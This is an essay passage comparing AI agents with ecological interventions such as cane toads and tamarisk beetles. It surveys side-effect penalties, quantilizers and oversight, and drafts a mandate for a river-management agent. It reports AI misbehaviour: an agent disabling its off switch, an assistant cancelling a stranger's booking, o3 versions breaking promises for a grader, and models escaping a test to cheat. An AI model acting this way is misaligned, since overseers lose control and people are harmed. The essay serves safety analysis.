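The simplest remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is to forbid the robot to change anything the goal doesn't name. Any gain on the stated goal is then a real gain, because everything else stays the same. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that if the goal doesn't mention the height of a growing tree, the robot has to keep cutting the tree back. The same problem would arise throughout a valley, where many things grow, die and move by themselves.

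A softer approach is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

total reward = task reward − β × (deviation of the current state from a baseline state)

The designer chooses β. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, want a penalty large enough to stop a robot from breaking a vase to save a few steps, but small enough to let it break eggs for an omelette. They measure the deviation by relative reachability:

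deviation = average over all states *s* of max(R(baseline; *s*) − R(current; *s*), 0)

R(*x*; *s*) measures how easily the agent could get from state *x* to state *s*, on a scale from 0 (it never could) to 1 (it is already there). In the simplest version, any state the agent can eventually reach scores 1. Suppose a valley has ten states, and nine would remain within reach if the agent left a peat bog alone. If draining the bog leaves only five of those nine within reach, the deviation is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. Closing a sluice gate that the agent can reopen adds nothing to the deviation.

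Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related method called attainable utility preservation. The designer adds a set of extra goals that the agent doesn't pursue, and penalises actions that change its ability to achieve them:

reward = task reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)| ÷ ΣQᵢ(doing nothing)

Here Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could still expect to collect on extra goal *i*, and λ has the same role as β. The reasoning is that breaking expensive equipment makes many possible goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer should have written.

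Both methods worked in small simulated grid worlds. Without a penalty, an agent pushed a box into a corner and could never get it out. With either penalty, the agent took a slightly longer route and left the box movable. Turner and colleagues chose the extra goals at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects. But one version of their agent disabled its own off switch, because its penalty gave too little weight to delayed effects.

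A real valley has far too many states for the exact calculation. Restoration also changes a place on purpose. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses, partly so that the agent has no reason to avoid being switched off, so it could penalise removing a dam even if the removal made many good outcomes possible. Relative reachability can be set to penalise only losses, but its basic form gives every state equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from people which states matter more, though this brings back part of the problem of writing the goal.

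### Choosing a baseline

Both penalties also need a baseline, and each of the usual choices can mislead an agent.

| Baseline | Mistake a river agent might make | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The valley on the first day | Clear young trees that have sprouted naturally | Natural change counts as damage |
| The valley if the agent had never acted | Rescue fish from a drying pool, collect the reward, then put them back | The fish die in the baseline, so keeping them alive counts as a deviation |
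| The valley if the agent did nothing at this step | Open a gate that floods nests a week later | The penalty looks only at immediate effects |

In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, agents made mistakes closely resembling the first two. With the first baseline, agents took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it. With the second, agents rescued a vase from the end of a belt and then put it back so that it would break. The third baseline avoided both mistakes. Comparing forecasts of later steps can account for delayed effects.

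Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent should sometimes undo its own work. An agent that digs a temporary channel should fill it in afterwards, but the third baseline gives it no reason to. Doing nothing is also unsafe for an agent that controls something continuously, such as a car on a motorway. If a river agent runs a dam during a storm, doing nothing might flood the valley, so the agent would not be penalized for causing the same flood itself.

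They also describe a problem with environments where small actions have large, unpredictable consequences. Almost any action there leads to a different future, so a strong penalty stops the agent from acting at all and a weak one allows real harm. This is probably the most serious objection for ecosystems, where a wet spring or a late frost can change which species do well.

A baseline can still help people judge results. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines an agent's performance as detrimental if it is worse than deploying no agent. It measures the severity against a second reference point, the value of a world whose condition is unrelated to what people want. If a valley would be worth 100 without the agent and 20 in that unrelated condition, an agent that leaves it at 60 has eliminated half of the difference. But if the valley is already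 deteriorating, an agent can do better than no agent and still do a poor job.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

Penalties apply to whatever the agent changes. Another approach is for the agent to doubt that the stated goal is complete. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat a written goal as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. The agent estimates the probability of each candidate true goal *w*:

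P(*w* given the stated goal) ∝ exp(β × V(*w*)) ÷ Z(*w*) × P(*w*)

P(*w*) is the probability of *w* before the agent reads the stated goal. V(*w*) is how well the stated goal would have worked in the designer's original setting if *w* were the true goal. β is how good the agent assumes the designer is at writing goals, and Z(*w*) corrects for candidate goals under which almost any behaviour would score highly.

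Suppose an official writes "more salmon and more cottonwoods" after working only in valleys without peat bogs. The instruction works equally well in those valleys whether or not bogs matter, so the agent can't infer from it whether they do. If the agent gave each possibility a 50% chance before reading the instruction, it should still do so afterward. If draining a bog would gain 3 points if bogs don't matter and lose 20 if they do, the expected result is a loss of 8.5 points, so the agent should leave the bog alone or ask.

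Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot whose designer had planned for grass and dirt but not lava. A robot that took its goal literally drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design and avoided risk went around it. The second robot avoided the lava even when the designer had given it no category for lava.

The method assumes that the stated goal was right for the original setting. If the official had overlooked something in the earlier valleys too, the agent would learn the same mistake. The original setting also becomes a poorer guide as the climate changes and new species arrive, so an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar might do very little.

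### Limiting the search

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to limit how hard an agent optimizes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with an agent told to win money on the stock market, which might crash the market because its goal doesn't mention crashes. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as the plans that human river managers tend to propose. It ranks them by how well they serve the stated goal, keeps the top share *q*, and picks one at random from that share, in proportion to how common each action was in the original range.

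This puts a limit on the hidden cost:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of an ordinary plan ÷ *q*

If *q* is 10%, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so the expected harm can't be more than ten times as high. *When to use quantilization* explains that quantilization gets the highest expected score on the stated goal for a given limit on how much more likely any action may become.

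The bound is only as good as the original range of plans. If past managers usually drained wetlands, the top tenth of their plans may all do so. Plans that were safe in the past may also be dangerous in a drier climate.

A quantilizer's risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. Suppose one ordinary plan in 10,000 would destroy the wetland. With *q* at 10%, the risk could rise to one in 1,000 for each decision. After 1,000 independent decisions at that risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%. Quantilizers are therefore better suited to choosing a single ten-year plan than to setting a dam's gates every hour.

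### Changing the goal through consultation

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot whose owner looks at the world at regular intervals and then keeps the goal, changes it or switches the robot off. They show that this can guarantee improvement if the owner always names the attributes with the highest sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute *i* = (∂U/∂*sᵢ*) ÷ (∂C/∂*sᵢ*)

Sensitivity is the extra utility per unit of resource. At the start of the river example, an extra unit of water adds four times as much utility for the crops or the fish as for the wetland, so a goal that names only crops and fish is reasonable. When each of the three has 32 units, they are equally sensitive and the agent should stop. If it gives the crops and fish more water than that, the wetland becomes the most sensitive and the next goal should include it.

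The guarantee holds only if the robot never wastes resources and doesn't change much between consultations. Without the first condition, the robot could do enormous damage for a tiny gain, and switching it off immediately would be safest. Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring will work for agents that act at superhuman speed and scale, which is a good reason to limit how fast they may act.

A NeurIPS reviewer noted that calculating sensitivities requires the person's true utility function, and anyone who had that could give it to the robot. In practice, people can often notice that a wetland is drying out without knowing its exact value, but they have to notice in time. At Flathead Lake, reviewers could have approved the shrimp stocking at several yearly reviews before the lake trout that fed on the shrimp had grown into large predators.

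People who write contracts face a similar problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes how contract writers sometimes leave gaps on purpose, expecting a third party with better information to fill them later. A river agency could appoint a review panel to fill the gaps in an AI agent's goal.

### Written principles and judgement

Developers of language models write principles in ordinary words, train the models to follow them, and rely on the models' judgement in cases that the principles don't settle. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are both documents of this kind, and they cover unclear instructions and actions that are hard to undo.

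This approach suits stewardship goals better than a formula does. A model that has learned a lot about rivers can guess that "restore this valley" includes its frogs, and can ask when it isn't sure. But a principle about irreversible actions still needs interpretation, because an agent can close a dam gate an hour after opening it and still be unable to bring back the fish eggs that washed away.

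Models also don't always ask when they should. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compared ways of training small agents on examples of bad behaviour. None of the trained agents had learned to ask for clarification when they faced new tasks with ambiguous contacts. The paper cites earlier work that similarly concluded that models have to learn this from good examples. However, small agents are a poor guide to what the most capable models do.

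Models may also abandon caution when someone tells them to, as an open model often did in Northen and Wang's scenarios. Neither experiment measured how well a model follows its own developer's published principles.

Because of this uncertainty, some safeguards work outside the model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes two of them. Progent gives each action only the permissions it needs, and POLAR blocks actions that are hard to reverse. A dam could have a similar control that stops the gates from opening past a set point, whatever the agent decides.

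### A draft mandate for a river valley

The draft below is for an invented valley, where a water authority wants an AI agent to manage a dam and a planting budget. The figures are illustrative.

1. Purpose: Increase the valley's native fish, wetland birds and riverside woodland while keeping its farms in business. This list is incomplete. Before doing anything that would noticeably change something not on it, ask the review panel.
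2. Limits: Give the wetland at least 24 units of water a year. Do not use poison, build permanent dams or drains, or release any species that doesn't already live in the valley. Get the panel's written consent for anything that staff could not undo within two years. Do not ask others to do what this mandate forbids.
3. Independent indicators: A university team that the agent neither pays nor directs will count spawning fish, breeding birds and tree seedlings every year. It will also track ten other species, chosen at random and kept secret from the agent. It will make the same counts in a similar valley without an agent.
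4. Staged permissions: For two years, the agent may only propose plans for staff to carry out. For the next three, it may also adjust the dam's gates within 5% of the staff's schedule. It may then manage one side stream, and later the whole valley. The panel must approve each new stage after seeing the counts.
5. Stop rules: The agent must stop if any count is more than 20% below the level expected from the comparison valley for two years in a row, if the counts are two months late, or if a panel member asks. The dam will then follow a safe schedule written by its engineers. Every plan must explain how to stop safely partway through. Only the panel can restart work.
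6. Repair: Before each stage, the authority will pay an independent trustee enough to undo the planned work and restore damaged habitat. The fund will cover damage on anyone's land until ten years after the agent stops.

The water limit rules out the worst rows of the river table. If the agent gave the wetland only the required 24 units and split the rest evenly, the result would be worth 14.9 points, compared with 14.0 at the start. The repair fund covers all land, unlike the replanting promises in the tamarisk programme.

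The stages mainly limit the agent's autonomy. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose grading agents by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The distinction between autonomy and efficacy matters here because an agent with little autonomy could still do great damage if it controlled a large dam. The 5% limit therefore restricts how much the agent can change as well as how independently it can act.

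These safeguards would be expensive and slow. The agent would have to wait five years before managing even a side stream by itself, and the valley might deteriorate in that time. A truly similar valley may not exist. Small bird populations can also fall by 20% by chance, so the panel would have to deal with false alarms.

The mandate would catch some failures that its writers had not foreseen. Suppose the agent meets the wetland's yearly minimum by sending all the water in winter, when the farms don't need it. The wetland dries out in spring, and its birds fail to breed. After two years, the bird count is 30% below the level expected from the comparison valley, so work stops, the engineers' schedule restores the spring water, and the fund pays to repair the damaged habitat.

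It would probably miss a slower failure. Suppose the river has a mussel species that lives for 60 years, and the agent's steady flows leave silt on the gravel where young mussels grow. The adults survive, so even if the mussel is one of the ten secret species, its count barely changes for decades. By the time the old mussels die, there are no young ones to replace them, and the repair fund may have closed years earlier. Counting young mussels separately would reveal the problem, but someone would have to think of doing that.

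## What the cases share, and how AI agents differ from them

The table compares six of the interventions. It leaves out the harvest rules for ducks, tuna and cod, which adjusted an existing activity instead of starting a new one.

| | Cane toads | Sparrow killing | Flathead shrimp | Macquarie cat removal | Tamarisk beetles | Wolf snails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Fewer cane grubs | More grain | More and bigger kokanee | Safer seabirds | Less tamarisk | Fewer giant African snails |
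| Measure used | No proper count | Sparrows killed | Kokanee growth in another lake | Cats remaining | Decline of tamarisk | No proper count |
| What was left out | Predators that eat toads | Insects that sparrows eat | Where the shrimp spend the day; lake trout | A substitute for the rabbit virus | Replanting where the birds nested | Native snails |
| Earlier warning | Yes, but of a different harm | Yes | Partly, in published data | Yes, in the plan itself | Yes | Yes |
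| Time until harm was seen | 40 years to the first survey | About a year | 10 to 20 years | 5 to 7 years | 8 years | 10 years on Moorea |
| Could it be undone? | No | The birds returned, but people had died | No | Mostly, by a second eradication | No | No |
| What limited it | Predators that learned or evolved to avoid toads | An order to stop | Netting and fishing for lake trout, so far only partly | Removing the rabbits | Willows nearby | Zoo colonies of some species |

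In four of the six cases, the sponsors did not even get what they asked for. Shine and colleagues found that sugar production did not rise significantly after the toads arrived. Killing sparrows probably reduced China's grain harvest, the kokanee vanished from Flathead Lake, and nobody has shown that wolf snails controlled giant African snails.

Only the cat removal and the tamarisk beetles come close to fitting a common way of talking about AI. Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, compares AI agents to wish-granting genies and recalls King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and lost everything else he valued.

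### How many goals were too narrow

A narrow goal caused the harm only if a wider one would have changed the decision. By that test, two of the six cases are clear failures of a narrow goal, and a third is doubtful.

The wolf snail is the clearest case. Officials who counted the death of native snails as a loss would have had a strong reason to listen to the specialists and refuse to introduce it. In China, the order to kill sparrows was narrower than its purpose, which was to produce more grain. An official told only to raise the harvest would have had good reason to spare the birds for much of the year.

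Cane toads are the one case where a wider goal might not have helped. It might have led the Queensland bureau to wait, but even Walter Froggatt, who wanted to protect wildlife, did not foresee the main danger.

The other three cases had different causes. Montana's managers, like the Queensland bureau, skipped a test they needed even for their own narrow goal. The planners on Macquarie Island lost their countermeasure when the virus supply failed. USDA's conditions included protection for the flycatcher, but containment failed and nobody was clearly responsible for replanting.

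Officials dismissed critics in the toad, sparrow and snail cases, but "listen to the scientists" is too simple a lesson. VoxDev treats the sparrow campaign as a warning against overriding scientific consensus. In The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia*, Nigel Turvey blames consensus for the toads' introduction because it "restricted free enquiry". The toad plan also met the quarantine rules. A feeding study before the decision would have been more useful in the toad and sparrow cases than a count of expert opinions.

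It also matters who can insist on a study. Messing and Wright report that New Zealand made an environment ministry responsible for assessing releases, and that Australia gave part of the responsibility to an environment ministry. Agriculture officials in those countries no longer decide alone whether an agricultural project is safe.

### Holling and Meffe's general explanation

The ecologists Holling and Meffe proposed a broader cause in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* (1996). Managers try to make an ecosystem predictable by reducing its natural variation. This works at first, but the ecosystem loses resilience, its ability to absorb a shock, so the next shock does more damage. Meanwhile, the managing agency cuts research and monitoring and concentrates on controlling nature more efficiently. Society comes to depend on that control and demands more of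 it.

*Forest insects, forest fires, and resilience* (Holling, 1981) compares the control of forest fires with the control of budworm, an insect that kills balsam fir. Both kinds of control succeeded in the short term but left forests vulnerable to fires and outbreaks more costly than any before.

Michael Cox, an environmental social scientist, thought the theory was too loosely stated to test. In *The Pathology of Command and Control* (2016), he combined Holling and Meffe's argument with two related works and separated it into claims that researchers can check one by one. One claim is that control suppresses processes the ecosystem needs. Another is "lock-in", in which managers respond to the damage with more control and treat the symptoms instead of the cause.

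The tamarisk case fits this well, because USDA released beetles to control the trees while the dams that had favoured the trees stayed in place. Canada's cod fishery fits the claim about dependence, because fear of job losses kept the catch limit too high. But Canada had not cut its monitoring.

Macquarie Island only partly fits the pattern Holling and Meffe describe. Managers came to rely on one virus to control rabbits, and the rabbits rebounded as it ran out. But Holling and Meffe argue that further command and control can't solve such problems, and the second eradication largely solved this one.

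The theory fits the remaining cases poorly. The harm from the toads, shrimp and wolf snails came from adding a new species, not from years of suppressing natural variation. Officials did keep releasing wolf snails after biologists had documented extinctions, which resembles lock-in. The sparrow campaign was a clear case of command and control, but the government reversed it within two years of its peak. The theory therefore explains slow damage from long-term control better than it explains harm from a newly released species.

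Cox also describes the counter-argument that managing for one species can protect much else if that species needs the rest of its habitat, which is part of the reasoning behind the US Endangered Species Act. Whether a narrow goal does harm depends on how its target is connected to the rest of the ecosystem, as well as on how narrow the goal is.

Holling and Meffe advise keeping the "critical types and ranges of natural variation". This would improve the draft mandate for a river valley, though someone would still have to decide which variation is critical. A requirement to keep the river's natural range of high and low flows might protect the young mussels that the mandate overlooks, even if nobody had thought of them.

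### The safeguards, ranked by evidence

The following order reflects how well the evidence supports each safeguard, which is not the same as how much it matters.

1. **Tests before release.** Sustained attacks on other plants became much rarer among species released against weeds as testing improved. Messing and Wright report a similar improvement in Hawaii. Of 243 species released there, 22% attacked something other than their target, but there were no reports of attacks on native species by any that the state approved between 1967 and 1988. The newest releases had left little time to notice harm, and feeding tests miss indirect effects.
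2. **Rules for changing course.** Southern bluefin tuna recovered under a rule agreed in advance, although earlier catch cuts helped. The evidence comes from harvests that managers can adjust regularly, and it depends on governments following the rule.
3. **Independent monitoring.** Research surveys gave a better warning about cod than the trawlers' own catch rates did. Monitoring also revealed the flycatchers' nest failures in 2009, but by then nobody could remove the beetles. It ranks third because it prevents harm only when someone can act on the results.
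4. **Small reversible trials.** The abandoned baiting of 2010 was an accidental trial on a tenth of Macquarie Island, and it led staff to protect birds better the next year. But the shrimp's success in one arm of Kootenay Lake misled managers elsewhere, and even a small release of breeding animals is hard to reverse. Trials can also end too soon to reveal evolution. In 2006 Messing and Wright knew of only one study designed to test whether a released species had adapted genetically.
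5. **Reserves for recovery.** Zoos saved several *Partula* snails, and flycatchers did better at St George, where they could move to willows, than at Mormon Mesa, where they could not. These are only a few cases. None of the six tested a repair fund paid for in advance, which the draft mandate requires.

### What an AI agent could do better

A capable agent could find many of the warnings that sponsors missed. It could have read Northcote's work on Kootenay Lake, built a model of the food web and pointed out that Flathead's kokanee might not be able to reach the shrimp.

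Modelling has limits when nobody has collected the necessary facts. *Moving Toward a No-Analogue Future* calls for a full model of Flathead Lake's ecosystem, but expresses doubt that past events help much in predicting what new species will do. *Unwelcome and unpredictable*, by Shine and Phillips, describes repeated failures to predict the spread and impact of cane toads. In 1935 nobody had measured how toad poison affected Australian predators, so a model could not have included it. A good agent might still have noticed the missing data and asked for a test.

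An agent can also explain its plan before acting. Zhu describes a person who asked an AI assistant to move them up a gym waiting list. The assistant cancelled someone else's booking to do it. Few people would think to forbid this in advance, but almost anyone who saw it in a plan would object. Zhu suggests having a human or a second AI system inspect the plan before the agent acts.

Reviewing a plan works only when the reviewer can recognise the harm. The plan to release the toads was entirely open, and eminent reviewers approved it. A reviewer would need to ask what evidence supports the plan, as well as whether any step looks wrong.

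The largest advantage of AI agents is that people can correct them. They can switch an agent off, change its instructions or retrain it, none of which they can do with a released toad. But switching off an agent does not restore a bog it has drained. CSIRO therefore wants to combine AI supervisors with software rules, monitoring, reversible actions and human approval for critical steps, so that safety does not depend on any one of them.

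### Speed, scale and copies

People took between one and forty years to notice the harm in the six cases. An agent that set a dam's gates every hour would make 8,760 decisions a year. If a harm went unnoticed for eight years, as it did with the tamarisk beetles, the agent would have made about 70,000 decisions by then. Most of these would be trivial, and fish would grow no faster than they do under human managers. But people would have far less chance to review each decision than they do with duck seasons, which managers set once a year.

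Another problem arises if fifty river authorities use copies of one AI agent, because the copies may share a blind spot and damage every valley in the same way. Fifty separately hired managers would probably make some different mistakes, and neighbouring authorities could compare results. With the copies, a comparison valley would be much less useful unless people had kept the agent out of it.

### When the agent knows what the test rewards

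Tests on captive insects usually err on the safe side, by exaggerating what the insects will eat in the wild. Tests of an AI agent could understate the risk if the agent behaved better during testing than elsewhere.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested a related possibility at Apollo Research and OpenAI. During training, an automatic grader scores a model's answers. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what they want looks the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. To tell the two models apart, the researchers needed to make what the grader rewards differ from what the developers want.

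The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. They didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might recognise this as a test. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The conflict between the grader and the leaders was important because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that its developers shared it.

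Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise. The team compared early and late versions from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
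|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. It also broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not create its willingness to break it. Results were similar in a second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports.

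The team also tested harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over four stages of training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Their choices between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

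As a check, the researchers trained other models to please a known authority, and their method identified the correct authority in most tests. It worked less well for a model trained to please users. The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the versions tested had received no safety training. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the documents might have changed the models in unintended ways. The experiment is good evidence that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks earns a reward, but it can't show how often finished models behave this way or how they would manage a river.

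Agents may also go outside a test to get a good score. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that, during a 2026 security evaluation, OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into another company's systems to cheat.

None of the released species behaved like this. The closest match in the ecological cases is the Chinese officials who inflated their harvest figures for superiors who wanted good news. Tests before release may therefore be weaker evidence about an AI agent than about an insect. This makes the draft mandate's independent counts and secret species more important.

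### Which comparison holds up

The comparison between an AI agent and a government agency fits the sparrow campaign and the wolf snail, where broader instructions would probably have changed what officials did. It fits the toads and shrimp for a different reason. The sponsors in those cases acted without checking a basic assumption, and an AI agent could make the same mistake even with a well-written goal.

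The comparison between an AI agent and a released species is most useful for the tamarisk beetle. USDA's tests of the beetle's response to day length were sound, but natural selection later changed that response. An agent's old test results could likewise stop applying if developers retrain it or let it keep learning while it works. The comparison is weaker for the toads, whose poison and appetite stayed much the same after release. Nobody had checked what consequences those traits would have in the place where the toads were released.

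A critic could reject both comparisons. The toads, beetles, shrimp and snails caused lasting trouble because they bred, while a river agent does not breed and its operators can switch it off. Language models also already contain the information that people care about frogs and moths. On this view, failed pest-control projects may help people decide whether to import animals but be a poor guide to software.

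The cases can't show how often AI agents will fail, and the danger from breeding applies to agents only if they can copy themselves or release something that breeds. But killing sparrows and overfishing cod did great damage without any released species. People could have stopped both at any time, so the damage depended on how long they took to stop.

Better knowledge alone would not have prevented these failures. China's government had good data on sparrows, and Canada's had good data on cod, for about three years before they stopped the killing and the fishing. An AI agent would work for similar institutions, and officials who could overrule a biologist could also overrule the agent's warnings or give the agent instructions that never led it to look for the problem.
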